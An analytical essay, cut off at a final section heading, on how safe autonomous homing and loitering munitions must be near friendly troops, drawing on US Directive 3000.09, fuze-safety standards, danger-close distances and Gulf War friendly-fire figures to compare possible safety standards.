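# Soldiers' confidence in autonomous homing munitions: how safe they must be near own troops, and how that could be shown

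## Homing munitions, the soldiers near them, and what "safe" means

A homing munition is a missile, shell or small uncrewed aircraft that steers itself onto a target with its own sensor. A loitering munition flies over an area, searching or waiting for a target, before it attacks. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. These categories overlap. Some loitering munitions are autonomous weapons, others attack only after a soldier approves the strike, and many homing missiles fall between the two.

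Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to the UK Parliament, traces loitering munitions back to the 1980s and the Israeli Harpy, whose main purpose was to find and attack enemy radars. Later designs brought them much closer to the infantry. The American Switchblade 300 weighs about 2.5 kilograms, fits in a backpack and has a range of roughly 10 kilometres. A backpack weapon is launched in the middle of a ground fight, whereas an anti-radar weapon flies away towards enemy air defences. The people closest to a backpack weapon are often own troops, meaning soldiers of the side that launched it and of that side's allies, so it may hit them if it attacks the wrong target.

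How much confidence those soldiers would need, and what could justify it, depends first on what happens between launch and impact.

### From launch to impact

Designs differ, and some merge or skip steps, but a typical engagement runs like this:

1. Launch. An operator fires the munition towards a place, usually after setting where it may search, what it should look for and when it should give up.
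2. Arming. The fuze (the device that sets off the warhead) keeps the explosive chain interrupted until it registers physical signs of a real launch, such as hard acceleration, airflow or elapsed time. Before that point the warhead should not be able to detonate.
3. Search. The seeker, which is the munition's sensor, switches on and scans the search area: the ground within which it may find and attack a target.
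4. Detection. Software picks out something that differs from the background, such as a hot patch, a radar echo or a moving shape.
5. Classification. The target recogniser, the software that sorts detections into targets and non-targets, attaches a label: tank, truck, nothing of interest.
6. Selection. If several objects qualify, the munition's logic settles on one of them.
7. Attack. The munition steers onto that object and the warhead detonates.

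The weapons on this list differ in when a person makes the last decision. With a missile that locks on before launch, the gunner places the seeker on a particular tank and then fires. With a missile that locks on after launch, the gunner chooses a place and time, and the seeker finds the target in flight. With the Switchblade 300, a person decides again near the end. Watts relays the manufacturer's statement that an operator must approve each strike and can call it off if, for instance, a civilian walks into view. With a fully autonomous loitering munition, the last human decision is to activate it, before it starts searching for a target.

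An outsider usually can't tell which of these is happening. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munitions in Libya were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which the manufacturer disputes. Watts, who helped build a catalogue of such weapons from public sources, concludes that researchers generally can't classify a given system as autonomous, because they can't verify what its operator does. Nearby soldiers who see one fly over may not be able to tell either.

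### How the US directive divides autonomous from semi-autonomous

American policy depends on that last human decision. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, covers guided munitions capable of automated target selection as well as larger systems, but not mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous if it needs no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

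The Congressional Research Service (2026) matches these categories to popular phrases, with the human "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "in the loop" for semi-autonomous ones. It notes that the definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

The directive's glossary classes "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch homing munitions as semi-autonomous if the crew relies on tactics, techniques and procedures to make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets inside its "acquisition basket" are ones an operator chose. The basket is the patch of ground or sky in which the seeker can find something. The crew therefore has to predict where the chosen target will be when the seeker switches on, because a tank column moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres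 during a one-minute flight.

Now take one such missile and two fire missions. In one, an observer reports a tank company at a crossroads, and the crew times the shot so that the seeker opens over that company. In the other, the crew fires the same missile into a valley to hit whatever tanks of a certain model it finds there. The glossary counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, and it expressly does not count a model of tank. The missile is therefore semi-autonomous in the crossroads mission and autonomous in the valley, without anyone having touched the hardware. (The line is easy to lose. Watts quotes the definition without the words about selection by an operator, and glosses it as covering homing munitions that attack "prespecified target categories", which is just what the glossary excludes.)

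The semi-autonomous label offers somebody standing near the crossroads less reassurance than it might seem to. "Maximize the probability" sets no figure. The clause also concerns which *targets* are in the basket, and the missile will treat a friendly vehicle as a target if its seeker can't tell the two apart. Any competent crew would try to keep friendly forces out of the basket too, but the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do, not on whether the crew succeeds. A missile is therefore still semi-autonomous if its crew mistimes the shot and it flies towards a friendly truck.

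The word "select" is also ambiguous. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *problem defining autonomous weapons*, asks whether it means "detect" or really means "select". The 2023 glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target or specific group for engagement, which combines recognition and choice. Separating the two helps, because a munition can label every vehicle in view correctly and still attack the one that its commander wanted left alone. "Target selection" is clearer if it refers only to choosing one object to attack, after detection and classification.

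### A directive under revision and an order to move faster

The directive dates from 2012. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the January 2023 version its first major update. That version may already have been replaced. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that. In late July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still treated the update as pending and argued for tightening the existing definitions. The deadline passed around 3 September, and no news of a reissue had surfaced by 10 November. This is only weak evidence that the 2023 text still stands, since DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions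 Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive.

CSIS wants the revised definition to treat the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right. The kill chain is the linked sensors, software and weapons used from finding a target to striking it. Under that definition, a safety claim about the munition alone would cover only part of the weapon system.

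Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum and first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire on American service members. He also raised the possibility, which accident statistics would miss, that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting its own side or local civilians so that the United States would lose its bases and overflight rights. Gallego reports no incident, but his worries concern weapons that the army now wants soon.

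On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The next day Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle issued guidance directing the army to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" (artillery, rockets, missiles and similar weapons) by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, according to a National Law Review summary. The summary doesn't list which munitions the guidance covers, though homing ones are the obvious candidates. On 19 October the two officials in charge of preparing the new command wrote in a letter, "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. If combat supplies part of the evidence,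 soldiers will be near these weapons before the evidence is complete.

### Who counts as near

Soldiers count as near a munition that searches for its target if it can reach them while it is still active, whereas nearness to an ordinary artillery shell is mostly a matter of distance from the aim point. An *exposure* is an occasion when own troops are within reach of an active munition. Different soldiers are exposed at different steps of the engagement.

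The launching team is beside the warhead and motor at launch. Its main risks are that the fuze arms too early, or that the munition leaves the tube badly and lands on the team. Adjacent units may be a few hundred metres outside the search area. They depend on the launching team to draw a boundary in the right place on the map, and on the munition's navigation to keep it on the right side of that boundary.

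Soldiers who are far away when a munition is launched can still enter its search area later. Suppose a loitering munition has 20 minutes of search left and a friendly vehicle is driving at 30 kilometres an hour. The vehicle covers 10 kilometres in that time, so a crew that was well clear at launch can be in the middle of the search area while the munition is still flying. These soldiers might be an ambulance crew, a patrol that took a wrong turn, or an allied company on a different radio net. The launching team knows least about them, and they may not know that a munition is overhead.

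This is why soldiers can learn rather little from a safety figure per munition alone. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's defence laboratory, makes the general point that exposure to a risk grows with the number of systems in use and the time they run. People have more chances to wander under a munition that searches for half an hour than under one that searches for ten seconds, even if both carry the same recogniser.

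### What "safe" can mean

An engineer who calls a munition safe may mean only that it doesn't explode before it should. This is *fuze safety*, and it concerns the arming step. An infantry sergeant is more likely to be asking whether the munition attacks people it shouldn't. This is *engagement safety*, and it concerns everything from search onwards. An official who signs a weapon off as safe may mean that someone with authority has reviewed and accepted the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the safeguards.

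A munition with an excellent fuze that arms exactly on time can still destroy a friendly truck. A risk can also be accepted even though nobody near the munition would call it safe. A commander about to lose a position may agree to odds that he would refuse on an exercise with the same munition. The Department of Defense is fairly candid about this. Its directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything. That's reasonable, since a munition that never attacks would be useless. But the directive doesn't quantify "acceptable". It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability without specifying any, and the officials who accept the risk are usually not the soldiers exposed to it.

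Reliability is a different property. A munition is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires under stated conditions. Suppose the specification is to attack any tracked armoured vehicle inside a given square of ground between 06:00 and 06:20. At 06:12 a friendly armoured ambulance, which runs on tracks, drives into the square. The seeker detects it, the recogniser correctly labels it a tracked armoured vehicle, the munition selects it and the warhead works. The ambulance crew would be dead, but an engineer who checked the telemetry afterwards would find no fault.

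A munition can also fail without hurting anyone, as when its motor quits over an empty field. Watts recounts that British officials cancelled a planned 2012 deployment of the Fire Shadow loitering munition to Afghanistan because they doubted its technical reliability. That decision doesn't show whether Fire Shadow would have endangered British soldiers, because its failures might have been harmless.

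Under the directive, what happened to the ambulance is an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The term also covers unacceptable levels of collateral damage. It depends on what people intended, not on the system's specification. Dstl makes a matching distinction for evidence, in which *verification* checks a system against its specification and *validation* checks it against what the user needs. The ambulance munition would pass verification and fail validation, and the obvious remedy is to write a better specification.

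### The missing definition of a valid target

How much better can it get? Three situations, none of them exotic, are enough to cause trouble.

Armies have long used captured equipment, so own troops may be driving an enemy vehicle that changed hands as little as an hour ago. A recogniser that labels it as the enemy's model is correct, but the label doesn't show which side is now using the vehicle.

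Suppose a soldier is walking prisoners to the rear. Most of the people in view wear enemy uniform, and the law of war protects them because they have surrendered. Only the escort carries a rifle, so a rule to attack armed people among enemy uniforms would select the escort as the target.

An allied unit may arrive in the same type of vehicle the enemy uses. Several NATO members have operated the Soviet-designed T-72 tank, which Russia also uses.

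It is hard to define "valid target" in a way that handles all of these cases and that software can be checked against. "Vehicles of the enemy's models" wrongly includes captured vehicles and allies' vehicles of the same models. Adding "that carry none of our markings or transponders" excludes some of them, but not those whose panel is covered in mud, whose transponder battery has died, or that were captured too recently to have either. It also lets the enemy avoid attack by copying the markings. Adding "and whose crew has not surrendered" is correct in law, but a seeker may have no way to measure whether a crew has surrendered. "Whatever the commander would want attacked" gets every case right, and is roughly the standard the directive uses to define an unintended engagement. But it doesn't describe a property of anything in the image, so nobody can check software against it before the battle.

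Writing the rule is only part of the problem, because the sensor also doesn't record enough. If two situations give the seeker the same measurements but the munition should attack in one and hold in the other, no rule based on those measurements alone can get both right, however good the software is. Suppose 100 tanks of one model are moving about an area, and own troops are driving 2 of them, which they captured. If a munition attacks that model and finds all the tanks equally often, it will direct about 2 in every 100 attacks at its own side, even if its recogniser identifies the model correctly every time. More training images of the tank won't lower that figure. It falls only if the munition gets information from outside the image, or if somebody keeps the two captured tanks out of the area.

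Writing the specification would be a problem even with a perfect sensor, because no one can list in advance every circumstance that turns a target into a non-target. Dstl describes the problem in general terms. In a traditional system, engineers break a clear statement of intent down into precise low-level requirements, test those, and reason back up to the behaviour of the whole. Systems meant for uncertain environments tend to start from vague or ambiguous requirements, and it is hard to show that a vague requirement has been met. With machine learning, part of the specification moves into the training data, since each labelled picture tells the system to put similar things in that class. If every picture of a certain type of tank is labelled "enemy", the working definition of "enemy" includes all tanks of that type, whether or not anyone decided that it should.

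The Department of Defense seems to have run into the same difficulty. Its directive calls for "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI elements, it calls for testable requirements that implement the department's ethical principles and for tests that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", which it doesn't specify. Perhaps the drafters left the details to each weapons programme. But a definition of "valid target" would have to be part of the requirements for the AI elements, which the directive doesn't say must be concrete.

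The lack of a complete definition can't by itself rule a weapon out, because soldiers don't have one either. No rifleman gets a list that settles every case of a captured truck, and riflemen do shoot at their own side. But a rifleman who sees something odd can wait, radio someone, or notice that the armed man is waving. When a weapon can't keep an engagement within its commander's intentions on time, area and other constraints, the directive similarly requires it to break off or get further input from an operator. That helps only if something detects that the case is odd, and in the captured-tank example the image contains nothing odd to detect.

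So there is no complete specification of "valid target" to verify a homing munition against. Engineers can verify narrower claims, such as how often the recogniser tells listed vehicle models apart under given conditions. Concluding that "it will not attack us" also requires claims about who is in a particular search area at a particular time, and what they are driving.

### Three things people call confidence

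The word "confidence" causes nearly as much trouble as "safe", because three quite different quantities share the name.

A soldier's confidence in a homing munition is her belief that it won't attack her. That belief can be strong or weak for good reasons or bad ones, such as a demonstration that went well, a sergeant's opinion or a rumour about another battalion. It affects whether she advances under the munition or waits until it has gone, but it doesn't change the munition itself.

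Another is the recogniser's confidence score, the number that the software attaches to its own classification. A score of 0.97 for "tank" can be taken as a 97 per cent chance of being right only if somebody has checked that about 97 in 100 detections with that score really were tanks, and the check holds only for conditions like those in which they made it. Many recognisers also divide their scores among a fixed list of classes, so they may give a vehicle that isn't on the list a high score for whichever listed class is closest. Even if the 0.97 is accurate, it gives only the chance that the vehicle is a tank. It has no bearing on which side is using the vehicle, which is what matters to the crew of a captured tank.

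Statistical confidence describes how strongly a set of trials supports a stated bound on a failure rate. If testers run 300 independent trials and see no attack on a friendly vehicle, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of such attacks is below about 1 per cent, in conditions like those of the trials. The 95 per cent figure means that if the true rate were 1 per cent or higher, 300 trials without such an attack would happen less than about one time in 20. It does not measure the probability that the munition is safe or how sure any soldier feels.

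Soldiers' trust, a recogniser's confidence score and the statistical confidence that tests support can differ widely. A platoon may trust a munition completely after watching three good shots, though three shots support almost no statistical claim. A recogniser may assign a confidence of 0.99 to every image in a test and get a tenth of them wrong. The directive requires testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will behave as anticipated, but it sets no number, and the phrase could equally describe an official's belief or a test result.

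Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in how a system will behave. Dstl stresses that assurance guarantees nothing, and that the amount needed rises with the likelihood of failure, the consequences and the exposure. It also tells assessors to look for evidence against the system by trying to make it misbehave, and warns that if they find none, they probably haven't looked hard enough. For a homing munition near own troops, this would mean running trials that include the captured tank, the prisoner escort, the ally's T-72 and the ambulance that arrives at 06:12.

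## The risk soldiers already accept from their own weapons

Soldiers work within reach of friendly artillery and aircraft that could kill them by mistake, and armies have put figures on parts of that risk. Those figures are the obvious source for a safety standard for autonomous homing munitions, though they measure different things and nearly all leave out attacks on the wrong target.

### Danger close and risk-estimate distances

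An observer calling for artillery adds "danger close" when own troops are near where the shells should land. American field artillery doctrine has used a fixed distance of 600 metres for this, which is crude because a GPS-guided shell lands near its aim point and an unguided one fired at maximum range may not. The mission still goes ahead, but everyone takes more care, and the observer moves the impacts towards the target in steps of 100 metres.

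For bombs and missiles from aircraft, the American tables give risk-estimate distances, which are how far a soldier must be from the intended impact point for the chance of incapacitation to fall to 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. An air attack is "danger close" if own troops are inside the 0.1 per cent distance. In tables from the 1990s, that distance is 425 metres for an unguided 500-pound bomb and 100 metres for the lighter versions of the Maverick guided missile.

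The 0.1 per cent is the chance that one attack leaves one soldier physically unable to function in an assault within the next five minutes. The calculation assumes a soldier prone at exactly that distance, in winter clothing and a helmet. The figure isn't the chance of death, and it excludes wounds that don't disable the soldier within five minutes. The tables also carry a warning that the distances are for combat and are not minimum safe distances for training.

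An attack is still allowed when the target is closer than the 0.1 per cent line, but the ground commander has to accept responsibility for the risk and pass his initials to the people controlling the attack.

One chance in a thousand sounds small, but it grows with repetition. If a soldier goes through 100 such attacks, each independent of the others, the chance of at least one incapacitation is

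1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 per cent. After 1,000 attacks it would be about 63 per cent. It also grows with the number of soldiers. A platoon of 30, all lying at that distance, would expect 0.03 casualties per attack and 3 casualties over 100 attacks.

Risk-estimate distances don't cover the risk of attacking the wrong target. The U.S. Air Force's *Close Air Support* (2020) states that "close proximity" depends on the situation, not on a specific distance. It relies on detailed coordination with the ground force, and on a controller who directs each attack, to help ensure that aircraft hit the correct target. People therefore apply the risk-estimate distance after they believe they have identified the correct target.

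### The fuze standard's one in a million

People often quote one in a million as the permitted chance that a fuze arms too early. That is right only for the period before launch. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an earlier revision of the American fuze standard, sets different limits for different phases:

- Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence, at most one fuze in a million may arm or detonate.
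- Between that point and the exit from a launch tube, at most one in 10,000 may arm and one in a million may detonate.
- Between tube exit and safe separation, at most one in 1,000 may arm. Detonations must be as rare as practical.

Safe separation is the distance at which a detonation no longer poses an unacceptable hazard to the launcher and its crew. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a presentation from the US Army's Armaments Center, lists the same limits and dates the latest revision of the standard to 2017.

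*The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited* (Gladstone, 2003), a talk from Canada's defence headquarters, traces the reasoning behind that requirement to a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, an American ammunition research centre. According to the minutes, a proper objective would give a reasonably good chance of firing the whole stockpile of an item without a death. Engineers could meet that objective with two independent safety features that each fail once in 2,500 times. Both would fail together once in 6.25 million times (2,500 × 2,500), which is safer than the one in five million mentioned at the meeting.

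That multiplication works only if the features really are independent. Two locks that open under the same jolt are closer to one lock.

Redington describes how engineers apply the method to a whole fuze. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could combine to cause an accident, and give each failure a cautious probability. They multiply the probabilities if an accident requires several independent failures, and add them, as an approximation, if any one failure would be enough. In its guidance, the army's fuze review board puts the probability of software failure on the order of 100 per cent. Engineers can stop analysing the software branch if an independent safeguard with a low failure rate still keeps the total within the limit.

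If they treated a target recogniser the same way, they would assume that it always labels own troops as targets and ask what else prevents the attack. For many homing munitions, the answer would be a boundary on the map and the launching team's knowledge of who is inside it.

Gladstone also says that the one-in-a-million figure is far stricter than the risks people accept elsewhere, such as a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of death in traffic or the 3.64 accidents per 1,000 US soldiers in 1998. The gap is less clear than it looks, because the first figure is per fuze and the others are per person per year. He explains the difference by saying that soldiers can accept being shot at but won't accept being hurt by an inadvertent failure of their own weapons. That seems right, though he cites no survey of soldiers to support it.

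### Range danger zones and the system safety table

Training ranges also use a limit of one in a million. Gladstone cites NATO and US Army rules under which the peacetime chance that a projectile or fragment reaches a place where a person is standing must not exceed that figure. He doesn't say what the chance is measured per, but it is presumably per round fired. Range staff turn such limits into danger zones, areas on a map that cover the places where rounds and fragments might land. The Department of the Army's *Range Safety* (2012) shows three types of zone and allows certain people inside one, subject to restrictions and a risk assessment. Commanders can also ask to deviate from the zones, and the U.S. Army requires them to explain why the deviation is necessary, how training would suffer without it, what measures reduce the hazard and how much risk remains.

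The American system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers any kind of accident. Engineers list a system's hazards and rate each one by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability over the life of an item. A death counts as catastrophic. The standard suggests calling a probability "occasional" between one in 100 and one in 1,000, "remote" between one in 1,000 and one in a million, and "improbable" below that. A catastrophic hazard is rated high risk if it is occasional, serious if remote and medium if improbable. The rating determines how senior the official who accepts the risk must be.

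An attack on a friendly vehicle would clearly count as catastrophic, so this table covers it. But the "remote" band spans a factor of 1,000. A homing munition flies once, so the life of the item includes a single attack. If each munition has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting own troops and an army fires 10,000 of them, it should expect about one such attack, yet the hazard would still count as "remote".

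| Yardstick | Figure | Chance of what | Per what | Covers an attack on the wrong target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-estimate distance | 0.1% | One prone soldier incapacitated within five minutes | Attack | No |
| Fuze before the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | Arming or detonation | Fuze | No |
| Fuze between tube exit and safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | Arming | Fuze | No |
| Peacetime range rule | 1 in 1,000,000 | Projectile or fragment reaching a person's location | Presumably round | No |
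| System safety, "remote" | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Any accident the engineers list | Life of one item | Yes, if they list it |

### Why a homing munition strains the distance rules

A risk-estimate distance starts from the intended impact point, which suits a shell. The danger from an autonomous homing munition has two parts. If *b(d)* is the risk from blast and fragments at distance *d* from the intended target, and *s* is the risk that the munition selects the soldier's own vehicle or position instead, then for small probabilities

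risk ≈ *b(d)* + *s*.

Moving away from the target reduces *b(d)* but does not change *s* until the soldier leaves the search area. Suppose a munition has the Maverick's blast figures and *s* is 0.2 per cent throughout its search area. The soldier's risk is about 0.3 per cent at 100 metres from the target and still about 0.2 per cent at 1,000 metres, so no position inside the search area meets the ordinary danger-close figure. The driver of a tracked ambulance far from the target could well be in more danger than an infantryman lying 150 metres from it, because the ambulance looks more like a target.

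A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 0.13 square kilometres, whereas a search area of 3 by 3 kilometres covers 9, about 70 times as much. A staff officer could treat the whole search area as the danger zone. That would be safe if the munition stayed inside it and nobody entered, but the zone would often include the ground that the infantry are fighting over.

The 1990s tables do allow for guidance failures in laser-guided bombs, by giving the distances for a bomb that falls unguided. This is reasonable because such a bomb still lands somewhere along the path on which the crew released it. A homing munition, however, may go wrong even when its guidance works, by flying to the wrong vehicle.

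Some cluster bombs in the same tables also stay dangerous after delivery, either because their bomblets explode at random times or because they scatter mines. The tables list blast distances for these weapons but include advice against using them near troops in contact with the enemy. This suggests the compilers recognized that a set distance gives limited protection from a weapon that can kill people who arrive later. A loitering munition poses the same problem for as long as it is in flight.

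*MIL-STD-1316E* requires engineers to calculate the failure rate until the munition is a safe distance from its launcher, or until own troops and their equipment "no longer need protection". The second endpoint would fit autonomous homing munitions better. If a munition may turn towards own troops at any time in its search, they would need protection until the end of the flight. The drafters were almost certainly thinking of fuzes, not target recognisers, so this is a suggestion for a future rule and not an interpretation of the existing one.

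### What friendly-fire counts can supply

None of the manuals gives a figure for how often people attack their own side. The usual substitute is the share of casualties caused by friendly fire, and the best-known figures are from the 1991 Gulf War. Official American counts attribute 35 of 148 US deaths in action (24 per cent) and 72 of 467 wounded (15 per cent) to friendly fire. Fire from other American ground units caused 24 of the 35 deaths, mostly among the crews of armoured vehicles.

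The American count covers only American troops hit by fire meant for the enemy. It leaves out ordinary weapons accidents, as well as the nine British soldiers whom American pilots killed after mistaking their vehicles for Iraqi ones. The 35 deaths make up 9 per cent of all 383 US deaths in the operation, including those from accidents and illness.

Whether 1991 was unusually bad is disputed. A widely repeated estimate from 1982 put friendly fire at under 2 per cent of American casualties in earlier wars. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment challenged that in 1993, citing casualty surveys from parts of the Second World War and Vietnam in which the share was 10 per cent or more. Friendly fire was also easier to identify in 1991. American tanks fired depleted-uranium rounds and Iraqi tanks didn't, so investigators could tell from residue on a wrecked vehicle which side had hit it. In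 earlier wars, many friendly-fire cases were probably recorded as enemy action.

A deeper problem with the share as a yardstick is that it depends on how many people the enemy kills. Suppose a force loses 100 soldiers, 10 of them to friendly fire. A new weapon then cuts deaths from enemy action from 90 to 40 and deaths from friendly fire from 10 to 9. The friendly-fire share rises from 10 to 18 per cent even though both kinds of death have fallen. The Iraqi army killed relatively few Americans in 1991, which must account for some of the 24 per cent.

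Comparing a munition with human gunners requires the rate of attacks on own troops, per engagement or per exposure. The Gulf War count includes the attacks but not the number of times a crew looked at a friendly vehicle and correctly held fire. It shows that trained people with good equipment make these mistakes, but it can't be used to work out how often a machine could make them and still be an improvement.

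### No risk at all

The strictest standard for a homing munition, which follows from Gladstone's remark about soldiers, is that it should never attack its own side's troops. On this view, enemy fire is part of a soldier's job, but an attack by a friendly weapon is the fault of whoever designed, bought or launched it.

On some missions, a launching team can bring the risk to friendly troops very close to zero by firing only where no friendly unit could reach the search area before the munition's flight ends. But zero risk can't be a requirement for the munition itself, because no amount of testing can show that a probability is zero. A platoon that refuses every munition with some risk also has to stop the enemy tank in another way, perhaps by getting closer to it.

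Someone who prefers the strict standard could fall back on the Picatinny version and require a good chance that no munition in the whole stockpile ever hits own troops. If an army expects to fire 10,000 munitions near its own soldiers and wants a 90 per cent chance of no such attack, the permitted risk *p* per munition satisfies (1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.9, so *p* is about one in 95,000. That is about ten times looser than the fuze figure and about a hundred times stricter than the danger-close figure, although the danger-close figure is the risk to a single soldier and this one is the risk of any attack on own troops.

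### No worse than artillery

Artillery sets a less demanding standard. Soldiers already advance behind shellfire, and commanders formally accept the risk. If a homing munition does the same job at the same or lower risk, it seems inconsistent to reject it because it uses software.

The case for homing munitions is strongest when they take less ammunition to destroy a target. Suppose it takes five artillery missions, each with a 0.1 per cent risk to a particular soldier, to destroy one enemy vehicle. His total risk is about 0.5 per cent. A homing munition that destroys the vehicle at the first attempt, with a 0.3 per cent risk to him, is safer overall even though each attack is three times as dangerous.

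However, a soldier can reduce his risk from artillery by lying down, digging in or keeping his distance, and none of these helps much if a homing munition has classified his vehicle as a target. Errors in target selection may also repeat. A recogniser that mistakes one friendly ambulance for an enemy carrier will probably do the same with the next ambulance of that model, whereas the point where one stray shell lands is little guide to where the next will land.

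Artillery crews enter wrong coordinates and observers misidentify units, but risk-estimate distances leave out these mistakes because they start from the intended impact point. A fair comparison with autonomous homing munitions would include them in artillery's risk. There would then be no ready-made figure for that risk, which would make artillery a much less convenient standard.

### No worse than a human choosing the target

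If a machine takes over the choice of target, the natural benchmark is the person who used to make that choice. The 1991 deaths are the best argument for this standard, because they show that human choice protects own troops much less well than people like to think. But comparing the recogniser directly with the gunner may be the wrong test. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (*Ethics and Armed Forces*, 2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues for comparing humans using autonomous weapons with humans using ordinary ones.

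Wood is answering critics who argue that using autonomous weapons would be indiscriminate because they are too unreliable to distinguish combatants from civilians. He begins by arguing that even a rifle has no single chance of jamming. It jams less in a temperate forest than in a swamp, and less in a swamp than in a sandy desert, and a sandstorm can change the chance within an hour. The chance also depends on the user, since a trained marine is more likely than a novice to clear the sand from his rifle.

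Wood then links reliability to prediction. People can rely on a system in a situation only if they can predict what it will do there, and some people can predict this better than others. A dog's owner, for example, can predict behavior that baffles a stranger. Wood therefore argues that a weapon's reliability should be judged for a given task and a given user, because one general score would mislead. Reliability also depends on the maintenance crew's skill.

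Wood's hardest case is the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes on the strongest radio source in its field of view and can't distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a crew fires it where both are present and it hits the civilian one, he denies that the missile was unreliable. He considers its misbehavior predictable and blames the people who used it in the wrong place. The same reasoning would apply to the munition that attacks a captured tank with a friendly crew, provided that the launching team could have known about the tank.

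Wood seems right to treat the munition and its team as the unit of comparison. Together they can do better than the recogniser alone, because the team may know where the captured tanks are. They can also do worse, if the team launches carelessly because the recogniser scored well in tests. However, his article is about civilians and presents no data. Applying it to own troops also reveals a gap, because the soldier at risk is usually neither the user nor involved in the task. An allied patrol can't judge the competence of a launching team it can't see, so "reliable for this task with this user" has to account for who else may be within reach.

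A weapon's reputation can still suffer under the comparison Wood proposes, as long as every attack on own troops counts against the team and its weapon together, whoever was to blame. If the comparison counted only faults of the machine, nothing could damage the weapon's reputation, because someone could always blame the user.

It is harder to settle whether operators can predict what a homing munition will do. Wood notes that opaque systems, such as combat dogs and human soldiers, can be reliable despite some potential for surprise. But a handler gets to know a dog by working with it for years. A homing munition flies only once, so its operator has to learn from the flights of other munitions with the same software. That can work for common situations, but earlier flights may not have included a rarer one, such as a friendly crew in a newly captured vehicle.

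An autonomous munition could hit friendly troops in a smaller share of engagements than human gunners do and still harm more of them overall, if it makes attacks easier and so more frequent. Suppose gunners with ordinary missiles hit their own side in one of every 500 engagements, and teams with autonomous munitions do so in one of every 1,000. If the new weapon raises the number of engagements from 1,000 to 3,000, the mistaken attacks rise from two to three.

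### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British safety law, whoever creates a risk must reduce it until the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This standard doesn't depend on a comparison with a human or an artillery battery. The fuze standard already partly reflects this idea, since it calls for detonations before safe separation to be as rare as practical.

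For a homing munition, this would mean that the programme has to keep making easy safety improvements even after the munition has a passing score. If an easy change to the search boundary would keep the munition away from a road used by friendly troops, the programme would have to make it, however good the recogniser already is.

The standard sets no upper limit on risk, though, so a dangerous munition passes if every improvement is too expensive. Civil regulators address this by adding a limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that workers should ordinarily face a yearly risk of death of no more than about one in 1,000. A soldier at the danger-close line takes a one-in-1,000 risk of incapacitation in a single attack, so someone would have to set a looser limit for wartime.

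Measured risk can also depend on where the measurement is taken. *D-BOP RIG 2.0* (2026), the Department of Defense's guide to the blast from soldiers' own weapons, maps the modeled pressure around a weapon. Sensors on a soldier's body may register more than twice the pressure that a probe in open air would, because the blast reflects off the body and its surroundings. The department adjusted its scale to estimate the worst case for the wearer. Similarly, a homing munition's risk averaged over a whole search area could look low even if the crews of one type of friendly vehicle faced most of it.

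### Fewer own losses overall

The remaining standard is to count all own losses, whether from enemy fire or friendly munitions, and accept the weapon if the total falls. Danger-close attacks already depend on this reasoning. A commander who initials an attack 80 metres from his soldiers expects the bomb to kill fewer of them than the enemy would. In the example with 100 losses, the new weapon saved 51 soldiers, but a rule based only on the rising friendly-fire share would have excluded it.

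An estimate of lives saved depends on a model of what the enemy would have done without the weapon, because nobody can observe that battle. Those who want the weapon have every reason to choose an optimistic model. The total also doesn't show who was killed. A munition might save 20 infantrymen and kill 3 ambulance drivers who gained nothing from the attack and didn't know it was under way. Gladstone's soldiers, who accept enemy fire but not the failures of their own weapons, would object even if the weapon saved more of them than it killed.

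A limit on the risk to any one group would answer much of that objection. The overall total would then determine whether the munition is worth having, and the limit would determine where a team may launch it. The one-in-1,000 danger-close line is a plausible starting point for the limit because commanders already know what it requires. They would have to apply it to the whole exposure, including the chance that the munition selects the friendly vehicle, and count every soldier inside.

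## What soldiers say they would need, and when their trust is warranted

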